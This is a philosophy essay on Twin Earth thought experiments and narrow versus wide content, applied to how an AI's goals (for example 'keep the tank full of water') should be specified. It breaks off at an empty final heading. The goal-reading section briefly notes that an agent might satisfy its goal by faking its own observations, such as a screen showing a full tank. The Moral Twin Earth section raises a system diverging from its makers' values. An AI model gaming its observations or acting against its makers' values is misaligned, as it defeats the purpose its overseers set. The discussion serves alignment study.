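# Twin Earth cases and the narrow and wide content of AI goals

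## What are Twin Earth cases, and what are narrow and wide content?

Twin Earth cases are thought experiments about two thinkers who are internally identical but seem to think about different things because their surroundings differ. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam devised the original case in the 1970s to test theories of what words mean, and other philosophers soon applied it to beliefs and desires. It can also be applied to machines. Suppose a factory builds two identical robots to collect water. One works on Earth and the other on Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and rivers is not H2O but another compound, XYZ. The robots' sensors cannot distinguish the two liquids at ordinary temperatures and pressures, so both robots have run the same computations and made the same movements since they left the factory. One now has a tank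 of H2O and the other a tank of XYZ. Do they have the same goal?

An engineer's description of the robots does not settle this. Theorists often represent a goal as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number that an idealised agent tries to make as high as possible on average. If a neural network controls the robots, their behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. The two robots have the same weights, but whether they also have the same utility function depends on whether the outcomes the function ranks are amounts of H2O, of XYZ, or of something that covers both.

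The content of a mental or computational state is what the state is about, or what would have to hold for a belief to be true or a desire to be satisfied. An internal duplicate of a system has all the same internal properties, but its surroundings and past may differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* illustrates "internal" with a penny, whose exact copy must have the same shape but need not be in the same pocket. Narrow content is like the penny's shape in that it is fixed entirely by a system's internal properties, so every internal duplicate shares it. Wide content (some writers say "broad") depends partly on the system's environment or history, so duplicates can differ in it. Externalism is the view that at least some content is wide, and internalism is the view that content is narrow.

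Putnam's Twin Earth case persuaded many philosophers that the content of a belief can depend on the world outside the believer. Most people would probably start from the opposite view, internalism. Descartes supposed that all his perceptions and beliefs could be the same even if the world were nothing like what he took it to be, and that seems to require that their content does not depend on the world.

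### Putnam's argument

Putnam (1973) argued in *Meaning and Reference* that two assumptions about meaning, which he found throughout the history of the subject, cannot both be satisfied. The first is that a speaker need only be in the right state of mind to understand a term. The second is that a term's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the term is true of. Together they imply that a speaker's state of mind determines what the speaker's words apply to. Putnam gave the argument at greater length in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975).

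The story takes place in about 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry of what they called "water". Oscar is an ordinary English speaker on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth speaks what sounds like English and matches him in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Putnam claims that Oscar's word applies to H2O and his twin's to XYZ, just as they would in 1950, although chemists of the time would have needed about fifty years to discover this. A spaceship crew from Earth would at first assume that the word meant the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ. The two Oscars are in the same psychological state but their words have different extensions, so psychological state does not determine extension, or, as Putnam put it, "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

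An obvious worry is that Oscar would happily have called a glass of XYZ "water" in 1750, so why not say that his word covered both liquids? Putnam replies that Oscar would have been making a mistake. When someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water", the speaker intends the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. What counts as the same liquid is a matter for science, and the answer may take a long time to arrive. Putnam contrasts two theories of how the word works across possible worlds, that is, across complete ways things might have been. For any world W and any stuff x in W:

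- on the theory he rejects, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff speakers point to *in W*;
- on the theory he accepts, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff speakers point to *in the actual world*.

On the rejected theory, "water" would have the same meaning everywhere but refer to H2O in one world and XYZ in another. Putnam instead holds that samples on Earth determine what Earth speakers' word "water" refers to in every world, so it doesn't refer to XYZ, even if XYZ quenches thirst just as well.

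All this assumes that water is a natural kind, a class whose members share an underlying nature that explains their observable properties. If the lakes of Earth had turned out to hold H2O in some places and XYZ in others, the English word "water" would have covered both liquids, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If there had been a huge number of different microstructures, anything with the right observable properties would probably have counted as water. Putnam allowed for this with "fallback" conditions, which apply when the samples turn out not to be of one kind. So the verdict depends on a fact about the samples as well as on the speaker's intention, and some philosophers doubt that scientific classification supplies facts of the right sort. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that externalism yields Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth only if it is combined with essentialism,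 roughly the doctrine that a kind has a nature it could not lack, and its author thinks that doctrine is untenable.

There is also a well-known flaw in the example. Human bodies are mostly water, so a man on a planet without H2O cannot be an exact duplicate of Oscar. A robot avoids the difficulty, provided its designers keep water out of its batteries and cooling system. So does another of Putnam's examples, in which the metals aluminium and molybdenum trade places. On Twin Earth molybdenum is the common metal, people make pots and pans out of it, and they call it "aluminium". Only an expert could tell the pans apart. Two ordinary speakers could then be in the same state, and one would be talking about aluminium and the other about molybdenum. (A robot with an aluminium chassis would bring the flaw back.)

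Putnam thought it important that a metallurgist on either planet could have told the metals apart at once, whereas no one in 1750 could have done so with the two kinds of water. Ordinary speakers rely on such experts, and Putnam called this reliance the division of linguistic labour. For example, someone can wear a gold ring, and care that it is gold, without being able to test it. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that he had the same concept of both. His word "elm" still applied to elms, because other people could tell the trees apart.

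### From words to beliefs and desires

Putnam's argument concerned the reference of words, and he was content to call the two Oscars duplicates in their thoughts. In *Other Bodies*, the American philosopher Tyler Burge (1982) argued that such twins have different thoughts. His Earthling, Adam, thinks, "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope," and Adam's twin thinks the same string of words. Adam hopes for water, but Burge says the twin hopes for something English has no word for, which Burge calls "twater". This step matters for goals because a goal, like a hope, is satisfied only under certain conditions. A river of XYZ within twenty miles would satisfy the twin's hope but not Adam's.

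An internalist can reply that the twins have the same thought and apply it to different things. Burge accepts that some cases work like that. Suppose Alfred believes of the apple in front of him that it is wholesome, and someone swaps it for an apple that looks identical but is rotten inside. His belief would now be false, but his state of mind could be the same. The twins may be like Alfred, each thinking of *the liquid around here*. Putnam encouraged this reading by describing "water" as having an unnoticed indexical component. An indexical is a word, such as "here" or "I", whose reference shifts with the speaker's situation.

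Burge answers that the reference of "water" does not shift with the speaker's location. If "water" meant "the same liquid as the stuff we call 'water' around here", an English speaker who travelled to Twin Earth, looked at a stream of XYZ and said "water flows in that stream" would be speaking the truth, since "here" would now refer to Twin Earth. By Putnam's own account, the traveller would be wrong. Burge adds two reasons for denying that Adam's twin has thoughts about water. It is hard to see how the twin could have acquired them, since neither he nor anyone he has dealt with has ever encountered water. And if he did have them, a great many of his everyday beliefs would be false, though he formed them just as carefully as Adam formed his. Even a general belief can be false for Adam and true for his twin. Suppose someone tells each of them, "Water lacks oxygen", and both believe it. Adam's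 belief is false, but his twin's is true if XYZ contains no oxygen.

On this account, Putnam's slogan needs correcting. A reviewer of Burge's collected essays, *Foundations of Mind*, writes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that meanings are in the head after all, but the world outside helps to make them the meanings they are. It is less clear how far the argument applies to a robot, because Burge's case against the indexical reading rests on how English speakers use "water", and a variable inside a control program need not follow English usage. For example, a designer could build a robot whose target is whatever fills the nearest lake.

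### Burge's arthritis case

The two planets differ in their chemistry. Burge described a case in *Individualism and the mental* (1979) in which the chemistry stays fixed and only the community changes. A man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. He tells his doctor that he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

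Burge then imagines the same man in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to rheumatoid ailments outside the joints. His body, his sensations and the sounds he hears and utters are all the same as before, up to the moment he speaks to the doctor. Burge argues that "arthritis" does not mean arthritis in this community, that no other word the man knows means it either, and that it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. So when the man says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief from the false one he expressed in the first situation, and this belief may well be true. He is internally the same in both situations, but the content of his beliefs differs because other people use the word differently.

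The argument also works for words that don't name natural kinds. Burge applied it to sofas and contracts too, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* quotes his claim that colour adjectives, action verbs and terms for social roles would have served as well. It needs only someone who partly understands a word and defers to others about the rest, such as a person who calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas" or thinks a contract has to be in writing. In a robot version, two identical machines could be given the same order to deliver a sofa, in two towns that draw the line between sofas and armchairs differently.

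Critics have objected that Burge's arthritis case relies on the thinker's half-understanding. McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, describes a rheumatologist who works out the concept of arthritis before his language has a word for it. His belief that arthritis is painful does not seem to depend on his neighbours. McKinsey concludes that Burge's case shows at most that content *sometimes* depends on the community, namely when the thinker's own grasp of the concept is poor. This seems a fair limit on the arthritis case alone, but Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, argues that a later case of Burge's needs no misunderstanding. In it, a man who uses the word "sofa" perfectly well comes to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious artefacts, not things to sit on, and proposes sensible tests of his theory. His internal duplicate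 lives where the sofa-shaped objects really are religious artefacts and would collapse under a person's weight. The first man has a false theory about sofas, while his duplicate has a true theory about another kind of object, and neither misunderstands his own language.

### Must the twins share a word?

A more recent objection concerns an assumption that both thought experiments share. Miller (2025), in *'Water' and 'Water'*, observes that when Putnam asks whether *the word* "water" means the same on both planets, he assumes that Oscar and his twin use the same word. If they use two words that merely sound alike, the difference in meaning is unsurprising and doesn't show where meaning comes from.

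It is hard to say what would make the two utterances instances of one word. They can't be the same word because they have the same meaning, since Putnam concludes that their meanings differ. Sameness of sound won't do either, because a word stays the same when a cold changes how Oscar pronounces it. Some philosophers say that uses belong to the same word if they descend from the same origin, but the uses on Earth and Twin Earth have separate origins, even though their histories are exactly similar. If Putnam accepts that the words are different, Miller replies that knowing a word is part of a person's psychology. Oscar and his twin would then differ psychologically, and the argument most needs the premise that they don't. Miller extends the objection to "arthritis". He does not conclude that externalism is false, only that its most famous arguments depend on a controversial view about words.

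Putnam seems not to have cared much whether Earth and Twin Earth speakers use the same word. In a 1973 footnote, he imagines the pronunciation of the Twin Earth term drifting until it becomes "quaxel", and he does not count this as a change of meaning. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) adds that how he treats the Twin Earth word depends on why he is translating it. He does not explain in these remarks in what sense speakers who use different words are psychologically alike, which is what Miller wants to know.

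This problem is less serious for the robots than for the Oscars. The robots are duplicates because their circuits and stored numbers match, so nobody has to decide which words they know. If knowing a word depends partly on the history of a planet's language, then it is not an internal property, and internal duplicates can differ in it. Miller considers a reply of this sort on Putnam's behalf but finds it unsatisfying because it leaves open what a word is. That gap matters for a theory of meaning, but much less for the question of what a machine is trying to collect.

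### Three responses

These arguments have won externalism many supporters, and the review *Semantic Externalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls it the new orthodoxy. But philosophers still divide into three camps. The usual names for two of them come from Gabriel Segal, who belongs to one of the camps himself.

*Extreme externalists* hold that all or nearly all mental content is wide, and they see little use for any narrow kind. Burge is the leading example, and others include Robert Stalnaker and Robert A. Wilson. If the two robots have goals in the sense that people do, an extreme externalist should say that their goals differ.

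*Extreme internalists*, among them Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Segal, deny that the thought experiments show any content to be wide. Segal's main argument starts from empty concepts, which are concepts of kinds that do not exist. People have reasoned about witches, ghosts and phlogiston (the substance that early chemists believed burning things gave off), and these thoughts partly explain what they did. Since there is no phlogiston, it cannot have contributed to the content of the chemists' thoughts. Yet they drew the same inferences and performed the same actions as they would have if it had existed. Segal suspects that the same is true of water, because if an empty concept can guide inference and action without any contribution from the environment, a concept that happens not to be empty should not need one either.

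An externalist might answer that the environment can affect a concept's content even if the thinker has never encountered the kind the concept is about. Ball (2007), in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*, accepts Burge's reading of the cases but denies that they show that a person must have interacted with a kind to have a concept of it. On this view, the fact that nobody has interacted with phlogiston does not by itself support internalism. But Segal's argument keeps some force until externalists can explain what gives the concept of phlogiston its content.

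Segal replies to Burge that it is odd to credit the patient with the concept of arthritis, since arthritis is inflammation of the joints. On his view, someone who thinks it can occur in the thigh has a different concept, which English has no word for, and wrongly uses the word "arthritis" for it. The patient would have this same concept in either community. But this reply has difficulty explaining why the patient gives up his belief when he hears the definition. If his own concept covered thighs, his belief could have been true, and the definition gave him no reason to abandon it. Sawyer notes a wider drawback, that internalists have to reinterpret much of what people say about their own and one another's beliefs.

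Segal also distrusts the intuitions behind the original case. In *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns* he proposes that everyday concepts of natural things cover what he calls "motleys", groups united by features that matter to the thinker rather than by a hidden essence. The word "cat", in its broadest use, still includes civet cats, which belong to a different family, and medieval writers described two quite different sorts of animal as unicorns. Segal thinks that Putnam and the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held a similar view of kind terms, attributed concepts shaped by their own scientific education to everyone else. Experimental philosophers who tested such cases did find that intuitions vary. However, Segal tentatively allows in the same chapter that concepts of particular individuals, such as those expressed by proper names, have wide content as well as narrow.

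*Moderate internalists* extend that compromise to kinds. They agree with Putnam and Burge that content in the ordinary sense is often wide, but add that the same states also have narrow content. One motive is to explain behaviour. Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that beliefs and desires cause behaviour through their content, and that causes work locally, so twins who behave identically must share a content that explains their behaviour. Burge answers that a cause can be local even if its classification depends on its surroundings. An organ is a heart because of its normal function in a body, so a pump with another function would not be a heart even if a surgeon could swap the two.

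The philosopher David Chalmers holds that all mental states have both narrow and wide content. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he applies the distinction to AI systems. He writes that if externalism is correct, an AI system's beliefs and desires probably depend on its environment as well as on its internal computational structure. Someone who wants to explain the system from the inside can still consider only narrow content. For a moderate internalist, then, the two robots want different things in one sense and the same thing in another. Philosophers who agree on this still have very different theories of what the shared content is.

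## What should an AI that values water count as water?

Putnam and Burge asked what a thinker's words and desires are already about. An engineer who builds the water-collecting robot also has to decide what its goal ought to be about. Suppose the instruction is "keep the tank full of water". It has at least three readings:

- On the *kind reading*, only the natural kind itself, H2O, satisfies the goal, however it looks or behaves.
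- On the *role reading*, whatever in fact does the job water does satisfies it, for example by quenching thirst and filling lakes.
- On the *appearance reading*, anything that gives the robot the observations water usually gives satisfies it.

Four cases distinguish the readings. The tank may hold liquid H2O, it may hold XYZ, it may be empty while a screen in front of the robot's camera shows a full tank, or it may hold frozen H2O.

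| Case | Kind reading | Role reading | Appearance reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid H2O in the tank | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| XYZ in the tank | not satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| A screen showing a full tank | not satisfied | not satisfied | satisfied |
| The tank's H2O frozen solid | satisfied | not satisfied | not satisfied |

No two columns match. Role and appearance are easy to confuse if Twin Earth is the only example, because XYZ does water's job and also looks like water. The screen distinguishes them, since it looks like water to the camera but nobody can drink from it. The distinction matters for AI because an agent may find it easier to manipulate its own observations than to fill a tank.

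The table assumes a job that requires a liquid, but ice would work well if the job were keeping fish cold. Most English speakers would say that the tank was full of ice, not water. Putnam counted two samples as the same liquid only if both are liquids and they share important physical properties. But he added that being liquid is sometimes unimportant, as when people speak of water in the air.

The philosopher Avrum Stroll objected that if water is H2O and ice is H2O, then water is ice, which he found absurd. According to *Externalism without Essentialism*, Putnam's answer is that things are the same only relative to some sort of thing, and that water and ice are the same *substance*. Different sciences use different sorts. Elementary chemistry groups ice with liquid water, while fluid mechanics separates them. An engineer who needs a liquid therefore has to ask for liquid H2O, which specifies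 both a kind and a physical state.

### Kind or role?

There is little reason to adopt the appearance reading for an ordinary tank. The camera is there to provide evidence about the tank, and a picture of water can't relieve thirst. A tank on a film set might be an exception. It is harder to choose between the kind and role readings.

One argument for the kind reading is that the engineer said "water". If Putnam is right, the English word already refers to H2O, and a robot that fills the tank with XYZ has not done what the engineer asked. A better argument is that the engineer may not know every property of water that matters. Putnam thought that people use words like "water" as they do because they know that many things have a common hidden structure, long before they can describe it. An engineer in 1750 could not have listed every property that might matter to the people who relied on the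 tank, but asking for *this stuff* covers the properties nobody has noticed yet. Putnam's XYZ is indistinguishable from water only at normal temperatures and pressures, so a tank of it might serve for years and then ruin a boiler connected to it.

Physics gives this argument some support. *Externalism without Essentialism* quotes the philosopher Erik Curiel, who argues that if some other stuff shared all of water's properties, the quantum theory of chemistry would be wrong. Any real substitute would therefore differ from water in some way, which a user of the tank might eventually discover. But the same paper draws a conclusion less favorable to the kind reading. Composition matters to chemists because it explains how substances behave. If XYZ behaved like water in every respect, chemists would lose their reason for treating composition as decisive. So the argument from ignorance justifies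 caution about substitutes, but it gives no reason to refuse one that turned out to have no relevant differences.

People mostly want water for what it does, which supports the role reading. They drink it, wash in it and put out fires with it. If another liquid does all this equally well, a robot that drains it from the tank because of its formula does not help its owners. Putnam left room for this reading. He held that the importance of a property depends on people's interests, and that one may call XYZ water "if one is using it as water". By 1980 he had also accepted that people would call a similar substance "water" even if its molecules had twenty hydrogen atoms and ten oxygen atoms. Surveys by Tobia, Newman and Knobe suggest that ordinary people use both surface features and deeper causes to classify such liquids.

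The role reading is hard to apply because someone has to specify the role. Water has many roles, and a substitute can fill one but not another. In fluid mechanics, any fluid with the right density, viscosity and similar quantities flows exactly as water does. Such a fluid would be fine for testing a pump but might poison anyone who drank it. The main practical advantage of the kind reading is that it covers roles the engineer forgot to list.

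### Heavy water and jade

Unlike XYZ, heavy water is real. Its hydrogen atoms are deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. It looks like ordinary water, but it is about a tenth denser and freezes at just under 4°C. Animals that drink nothing else eventually die. But some nuclear reactors need heavy water to run on natural uranium, because it slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, whereas ordinary water absorbs too many.

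On the appearance reading, heavy water counts as water. On the role reading, it doesn't count in a tank that supplies a kitchen, but it is the only water that counts in a heavy-water reactor. On the kind reading, the answer is unclear because it depends on whether isotopes matter. If only elements define the kind, heavy water is H2O, since deuterium is hydrogen, and the robot may pour it into the kitchen tank. If isotopes matter too, heavy water is a different substance. An engineer who chose the kind reading to guard against hidden differences would also have to choose the finer kind, which distinguishes isotopes, and would need to know quite a lot of chemistry to see why.

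The philosopher Joseph LaPorte imagines a "Deuterium Earth" with an ocean of heavy water. He concludes that chemists made a vague word more precise when they decided to count heavy water as water, rather than discovering that it was water. If LaPorte is right, a robot with perfect instruments would still have to ask whether to accept heavy water, because its instruction did not settle the question. *Dwatery ocean* (Massimi 2012) raises a difficulty for LaPorte's account.

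Leaving the question to chemistry faces a more general problem. The kind reading seems to need everyday kinds and scientific kinds to correspond one to one, and Weisberg (2006) argues in *Water is not H2O* that they don't. Chemists' kind terms often depend on context, and the complicated set of terms chemists use to avoid all ambiguity includes none that corresponds to plain "water". Even Putnam noted that "water" sometimes means the pure chemical and sometimes the stuff in Lake Michigan, which a robot that accepted only pure H2O would reject, along with the water in every other lake.

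The word "jade" turns out to cover two minerals. Jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, and nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Putnam remarks that their different microstructures produce the same textural qualities. He compared jade to water on an Earth with plenty of both H2O and XYZ, where "water" would cover both liquids. On his account, a robot that collects jade should accept both minerals if its designers' samples were a mixture. If the samples were all nephrite, jadeite would not count as jade, just as XYZ does not count as water.

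Longy points out in *Do we need two notions of natural kind* that "jade" showed all the features of a natural-kind term until the 1860s, yet now applies to two different minerals. An engineer who gave a robot the goal of collecting jade in 1850 could have meant the word to name a single natural kind and had no reason to expect trouble. Within twenty years the robot would have needed new instructions. The difference would have mattered a great deal to a collector who wanted one of the minerals for its own sake, though it might not have mattered to a carver, since both make good ornaments.

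### Water as a means and water for its own sake

The carver and the collector value jade in different ways, and the same distinction resolves most disputes about the tank. When someone wants water as a means to an end, a substance counts as water if it serves that end. If the tank is there to keep a crew alive, XYZ counts provided that people can safely drink it. Heavy water doesn't count, and ice does once somebody melts it. Whether the liquid is H2O matters only as evidence of whether it will serve the purpose.

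Someone who values water for its own sake does not want a substitute, however well it works. A conservationist might think that the Earth's rivers are worth preserving whether or not anyone uses them. If someone replaced the water in those rivers with XYZ, the conservationist could reasonably regard this as a loss even if every fish survived. The kind reading is natural here, although the conservationist might still have to decide whether isotopic variants such as heavy water count.

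An engineer who wants water as a means need not always program the role reading. A robot with the role reading might still fetch H2O nearly every time, because people have tested H2O for longer than any substitute. The two readings lead to different behaviour when H2O runs out and a substitute is known to be safe. On the kind reading, the robot leaves the tank empty and the crew goes thirsty beside a lake of XYZ. But a goal that admits substitutes also admits ones the engineer never considered. A robot told only to keep the crew hydrated might put them on intravenous drips. An engineer could therefore specify H2O as a safeguard, knowing that H2O is not what the crew ultimately values. For most tanks, that seems a sensible default until the robot can reliably test substitutes, and a poor one after that.

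### When the agent learns chemistry

So far the robot has been able to represent molecules. Suppose instead that its designers defined its goal using a simpler model of the world, in which water is a single undivided stuff, and that the robot then learns chemistry. The old model has a state in which the tank is full of water, but the new one has only arrangements of molecules, and the goal isn't defined for those.

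*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the general problem. De Blanc calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces the model in which its designers defined its utility function. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which classical physics defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

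A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over sensor readings, which stay the same when theories change. But that is the appearance reading again, and de Blanc rejects it because designers care about the environment and a signal is only a proxy for it. He proposes to translate the goal instead. Let *U*₀ be the utility function on the old states. A map φ gives, for each new state *s*, the probability φ(*t* | *s*) that it corresponds to the old state *t*. The new utility is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

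*U*₁(*s*) = Σₜ φ(*t* | *s*) *U*₀(*t*)

To find φ, a computer searches for a pair of maps between the two models, one in each direction, that make their predictions about the results of actions and about sensor readings match as closely as possible. De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believes that the corridor has four places, then learns that it has five. The search matched the ends of the two corridors and split the new middle place almost equally between the two old middle places. The agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is not computationally feasible for large models.

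This method compares only the structure of the two models and ignores the labels on their states. If H2O and XYZ respond alike to everything the robot can do and produce the same sensor readings, a tank full of either will correspond to the old state "full of water", and XYZ will get the same utility as water. De Blanc does not discuss this result, which is close to the role reading, at least for the jobs that the old model could represent. The screen is harder to classify because its image matches the old full tank, but what happens when the robot tries to draw water matches the old empty one.

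Putnam's theory suggests translating the goal differently, by finding out what the original samples were made of and giving water's utility to states that contain the same substance. On a planet without XYZ, the two methods might never disagree. The discovery of molecules does not by itself show which method is correct, since both are consistent with everything the robot believed beforehand.

People's ideas about what counts as water have changed. Aristotle took water to be an element, and the historian G. E. R. Lloyd, cited in *Externalism without Essentialism*, reports that Aristotle counted the liquid condensed from heated wine as water. That liquid contained some alcohol. Putnam maintained that Aristotle was still referring to water. On that view, a robot that had Aristotle's physics and took a tank of condensed wine to be water would be making a mistake that better chemistry could correct.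 Lloyd thinks it anachronistic to call Aristotle's classification simply an error, because doing so assumes a modern notion of pure substances.

### "The good" and Moral Twin Earth

Other words in an instruction may not behave like "water". In *Twin-Earthability and Internalism*, Chalmers argues that Putnam's cases work for names and natural-kind terms but not for the core uses of words such as "friend", "action" or "two", provided the speaker isn't relying on other people's usage. Moral words are a more disputed example, which matters if someone tells an AI to pursue "the good".

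The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a causal theory of moral terms that resembles Putnam's account of "water". Roughly, "good" refers to whatever property regulates how people use the word, so that their beliefs about what is good tend to become truer of that property over time. Boyd suggested that the property is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, including friendship, health and control over one's life.

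Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, attacked this theory with a thought experiment. People on Moral Twin Earth use "good" much as people on Earth do. They apply it to actions and institutions, they are normally disposed to do what they call "good", and they give it special weight in deciding how to act. But a different property regulates their use of the word. Suppose that on Earth the property is maximising overall happiness, and on Moral Twin Earth it is following a rule that one could will as a universal law. An Earthling says that killing one innocent person to save many would be good, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says that it would not be.

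If "good" worked like "water", the two speakers would be using it to refer to different properties, and both could be right. Their dispute would be like one between an Earthling and a Twin Earthling over whether a glass of XYZ is "water", which can end as soon as a chemist explains the situation. Horgan and Timmons think this clearly misdescribes the moral case. In their view, the two speakers disagree about what is good, and would keep disagreeing after someone explained what causes each of them to use the word as they do. So the two words seem to share a meaning even though their causes differ, which is the opposite of what Putnam concluded about "water".

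In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen replies that critics have overlooked part of Boyd's theory. On that theory, a community's word refers to goodness only if its members can learn more about goodness over time. The reply therefore depends on what happens as the two communities go on reasoning.

If the two communities' views converge, the same property is very probably regulating both words, and Boyd can agree that they share a reference. If their views never converge, even without bias or bad luck, some deeper difference must explain it. "Good" may play a different role in their lives, one community may have started with far worse beliefs, or its methods of moral reasoning may be unreliable. Väyrynen argues that in each case it is no longer obvious that the two communities mean the same thing.

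This reply weakens the objection, because Horgan and Timmons need a clear intuition and most people have probably not imagined the case in such detail. But it depends on a condition that Väyrynen does not claim to have shown is plausible. It is also less effective against a version of the problem with only one person. In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu imagines an astronaut who wakes in an alien hospital after a crash, sure that it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. A nurse then says that the astronaut comes from a planet where aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts, and that a brain injury must have caused the contrary judgement. Sinhababu thinks the astronaut should not conclude from this that pushing the man is right. In the parallel case about water, however, the astronaut should defer at once and accept that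 water is XYZ.

An AI that has to keep a tank full of water could be in the same position as the astronaut with the XYZ. On the kind reading, it can find out what its designers' samples consist of and collect the same substance. An AI that handled "the good" in this way would look for whatever property had regulated people's use of the word, perhaps by studying its training texts, and would then promote that property. Sinhababu's other example suggests why this is dangerous. Suppose sexism, racism and deference to the rich had been the strongest influences on moral language throughout history. The causal theory would then imply that sexism and racism are right. Someone who learned this history of the word "right" would have no reason to start believing that racism was right, and neither would an AI.

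*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* notes that many philosophers take Moral Twin Earth to show that the practical role of moral concepts helps to fix their content. This role belongs to the concept, which guides decisions and feelings such as guilt, whereas the role reading of "water" concerns what the liquid does, such as quenching thirst. An AI could have a concept with exactly the right practical role and still not know which actions fall under it, because both communities in the thought experiment have such a concept and they choose different actions.

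Designers who tell an AI to pursue "the good" therefore can't rely on that word as they can on "water" in the tank case. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes two ways to align autonomous systems with human values: build systems that can reason morally for themselves, or give them a broad set of values with rules for ranking them. It warns that the first kind of system might not arrive at its makers' values. If Horgan and Timmons are right, such a system could mean exactly what its makers mean by "good" and still disagree with them about what is good. Agreeing on what the instruction means then wouldn't stop the system from doing something its makers thought terrible.

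## Do people sort things by hidden nature or by appearance?

Putnam's argument depends on the judgement that XYZ is not water. He assumed that other English speakers would agree, and most philosophers did. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have since asked ordinary people about similar cases. Their results matter for the engineer's instruction as well as for Putnam's theory, because a robot that learned English from ordinary speakers would pick up whatever pattern those speakers follow.

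In this research, "appearance" usually covers what a substance does as well as how it looks. For example, the Twin Earth liquid in the surveys quenches thirst, so someone who calls it water may be following either the role reading or the appearance reading. The surveys mostly test these two readings together against the kind reading.

### Essences as placeholders

Psychological essentialism is people's tendency to treat things as having a hidden nature or history that makes them what they are. The psychologists Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed it in 1989 as a theory of how people represent categories. In their theory, people can think that something makes a lion a lion without knowing what it is. *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* explains that they thought a concept contains a "placeholder" for an essence, which different beliefs can fill. For gold, the belief might be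 about what it is made of, and for a hammer, about what it is for.

Psychological essentialism is a theory about what people believe, so evidence for it is not evidence that water has an essence. Susan Gelman, a psychologist who has studied essentialism in children for more than forty years, calls this way of thinking a cognitive bias. In *Childhood Essentialism* (2025), she points out that it misleads people even about animals, since the members of a species do not all share an identical inner property.

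Psychologists test indirectly whether children believe in essences. In one of the tests Gelman describes, a child learns one fact about a flamingo and a different fact about a bat, and then has to say which is true of a blackbird that looks like the bat. In another, the child hears about a newborn rabbit that is raised by monkeys and never sees other rabbits, and has to say whether it will prefer carrots or bananas. By the age of four or five, children tend to say that the fact about the flamingo is true of the blackbird and that the rabbit will prefer carrots. They also tend to think that a dog without its insides could not bark and would no longer be a dog. But in these tests the experimenter tells the child what each animal is. Without that help, young children more often sort things by shape and other surface features.

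In the best-known experiments, published in 1989, Frank Keil told children about animals and objects that someone had altered to look like something else. JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences*, a video demonstration of his method, contrasts a raccoon that becomes just like a skunk with a tyre that becomes a shoe. In the raccoon story, doctors shave and dye the animal's fur, bleach a white stripe down its back and sew in a sack of something smelly. Most five-year-olds said it was now a skunk. Seven-year-olds were less sure, and by nine nearly all the children said it was still a raccoon. Children of every age generally accepted that the tyre had become a shoe. But even the youngest did not always go by looks. Gelman reports that four- and five-year-olds deny that a porcupine made to look like a cactus has become one.

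Older children, then, will ignore an animal's looks and smell when they think they know what it really is. This doesn't show that they would also deny that XYZ is water. The raccoon was a raccoon before the operation, whereas XYZ was never water, so a child could be judging the raccoon by its past or its parents and not by anything inside it.

### Strevens's objection

The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2000 that results like these do not require any belief in essences. A child who believes only that being a rabbit causes an animal to hop and to like carrots can predict what the rabbit raised by monkeys will do, without any opinion about what makes it a rabbit. On Strevens's account, essentialism explains the data only because it includes the claim that children believe in such causal laws, and those beliefs would explain the data just as well on their own.

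Gelman, Medin and several other psychologists replied in 2001 that essences are needed after all. One could defend their position with the raccoon case. A child who knows a law about how raccoons look and behave knows what to expect of a raccoon, but not whether the animal on the operating table still is one. To decide that, the child seems to need some idea of what the doctors left unchanged, and the question about the dog's insides suggests that children look for it inside the animal. Strevens could answer that the child only has to believe that surgery can't turn one animal into another, which is one more causal belief.

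A later experiment lends him some support. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, told 240 American children aged four to nine about an unfamiliar social group, using general statements of the form "boys like blue". The children concluded that the group's properties were not accidental. But the four- and five-year-olds attributed them to upbringing, while older children inferred an essence when the properties were biological and an upbringing when they were cultural. Children can evidently believe that a category is real and has lawlike properties without believing that it has an essence. The result may not extend to animals, since Gelman reports that people across the world essentialise animals but differ widely in which social groups they essentialise.

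The dispute matters for water because the two theories attribute different beliefs to ordinary speakers. If people believe that water has an essence, which is what it is made of, they have a reason to deny that XYZ is water. If they believe only that being water makes a liquid clear and drinkable, they may never have formed a view about whether another substance with the same effects is water.

### Tea and salt water

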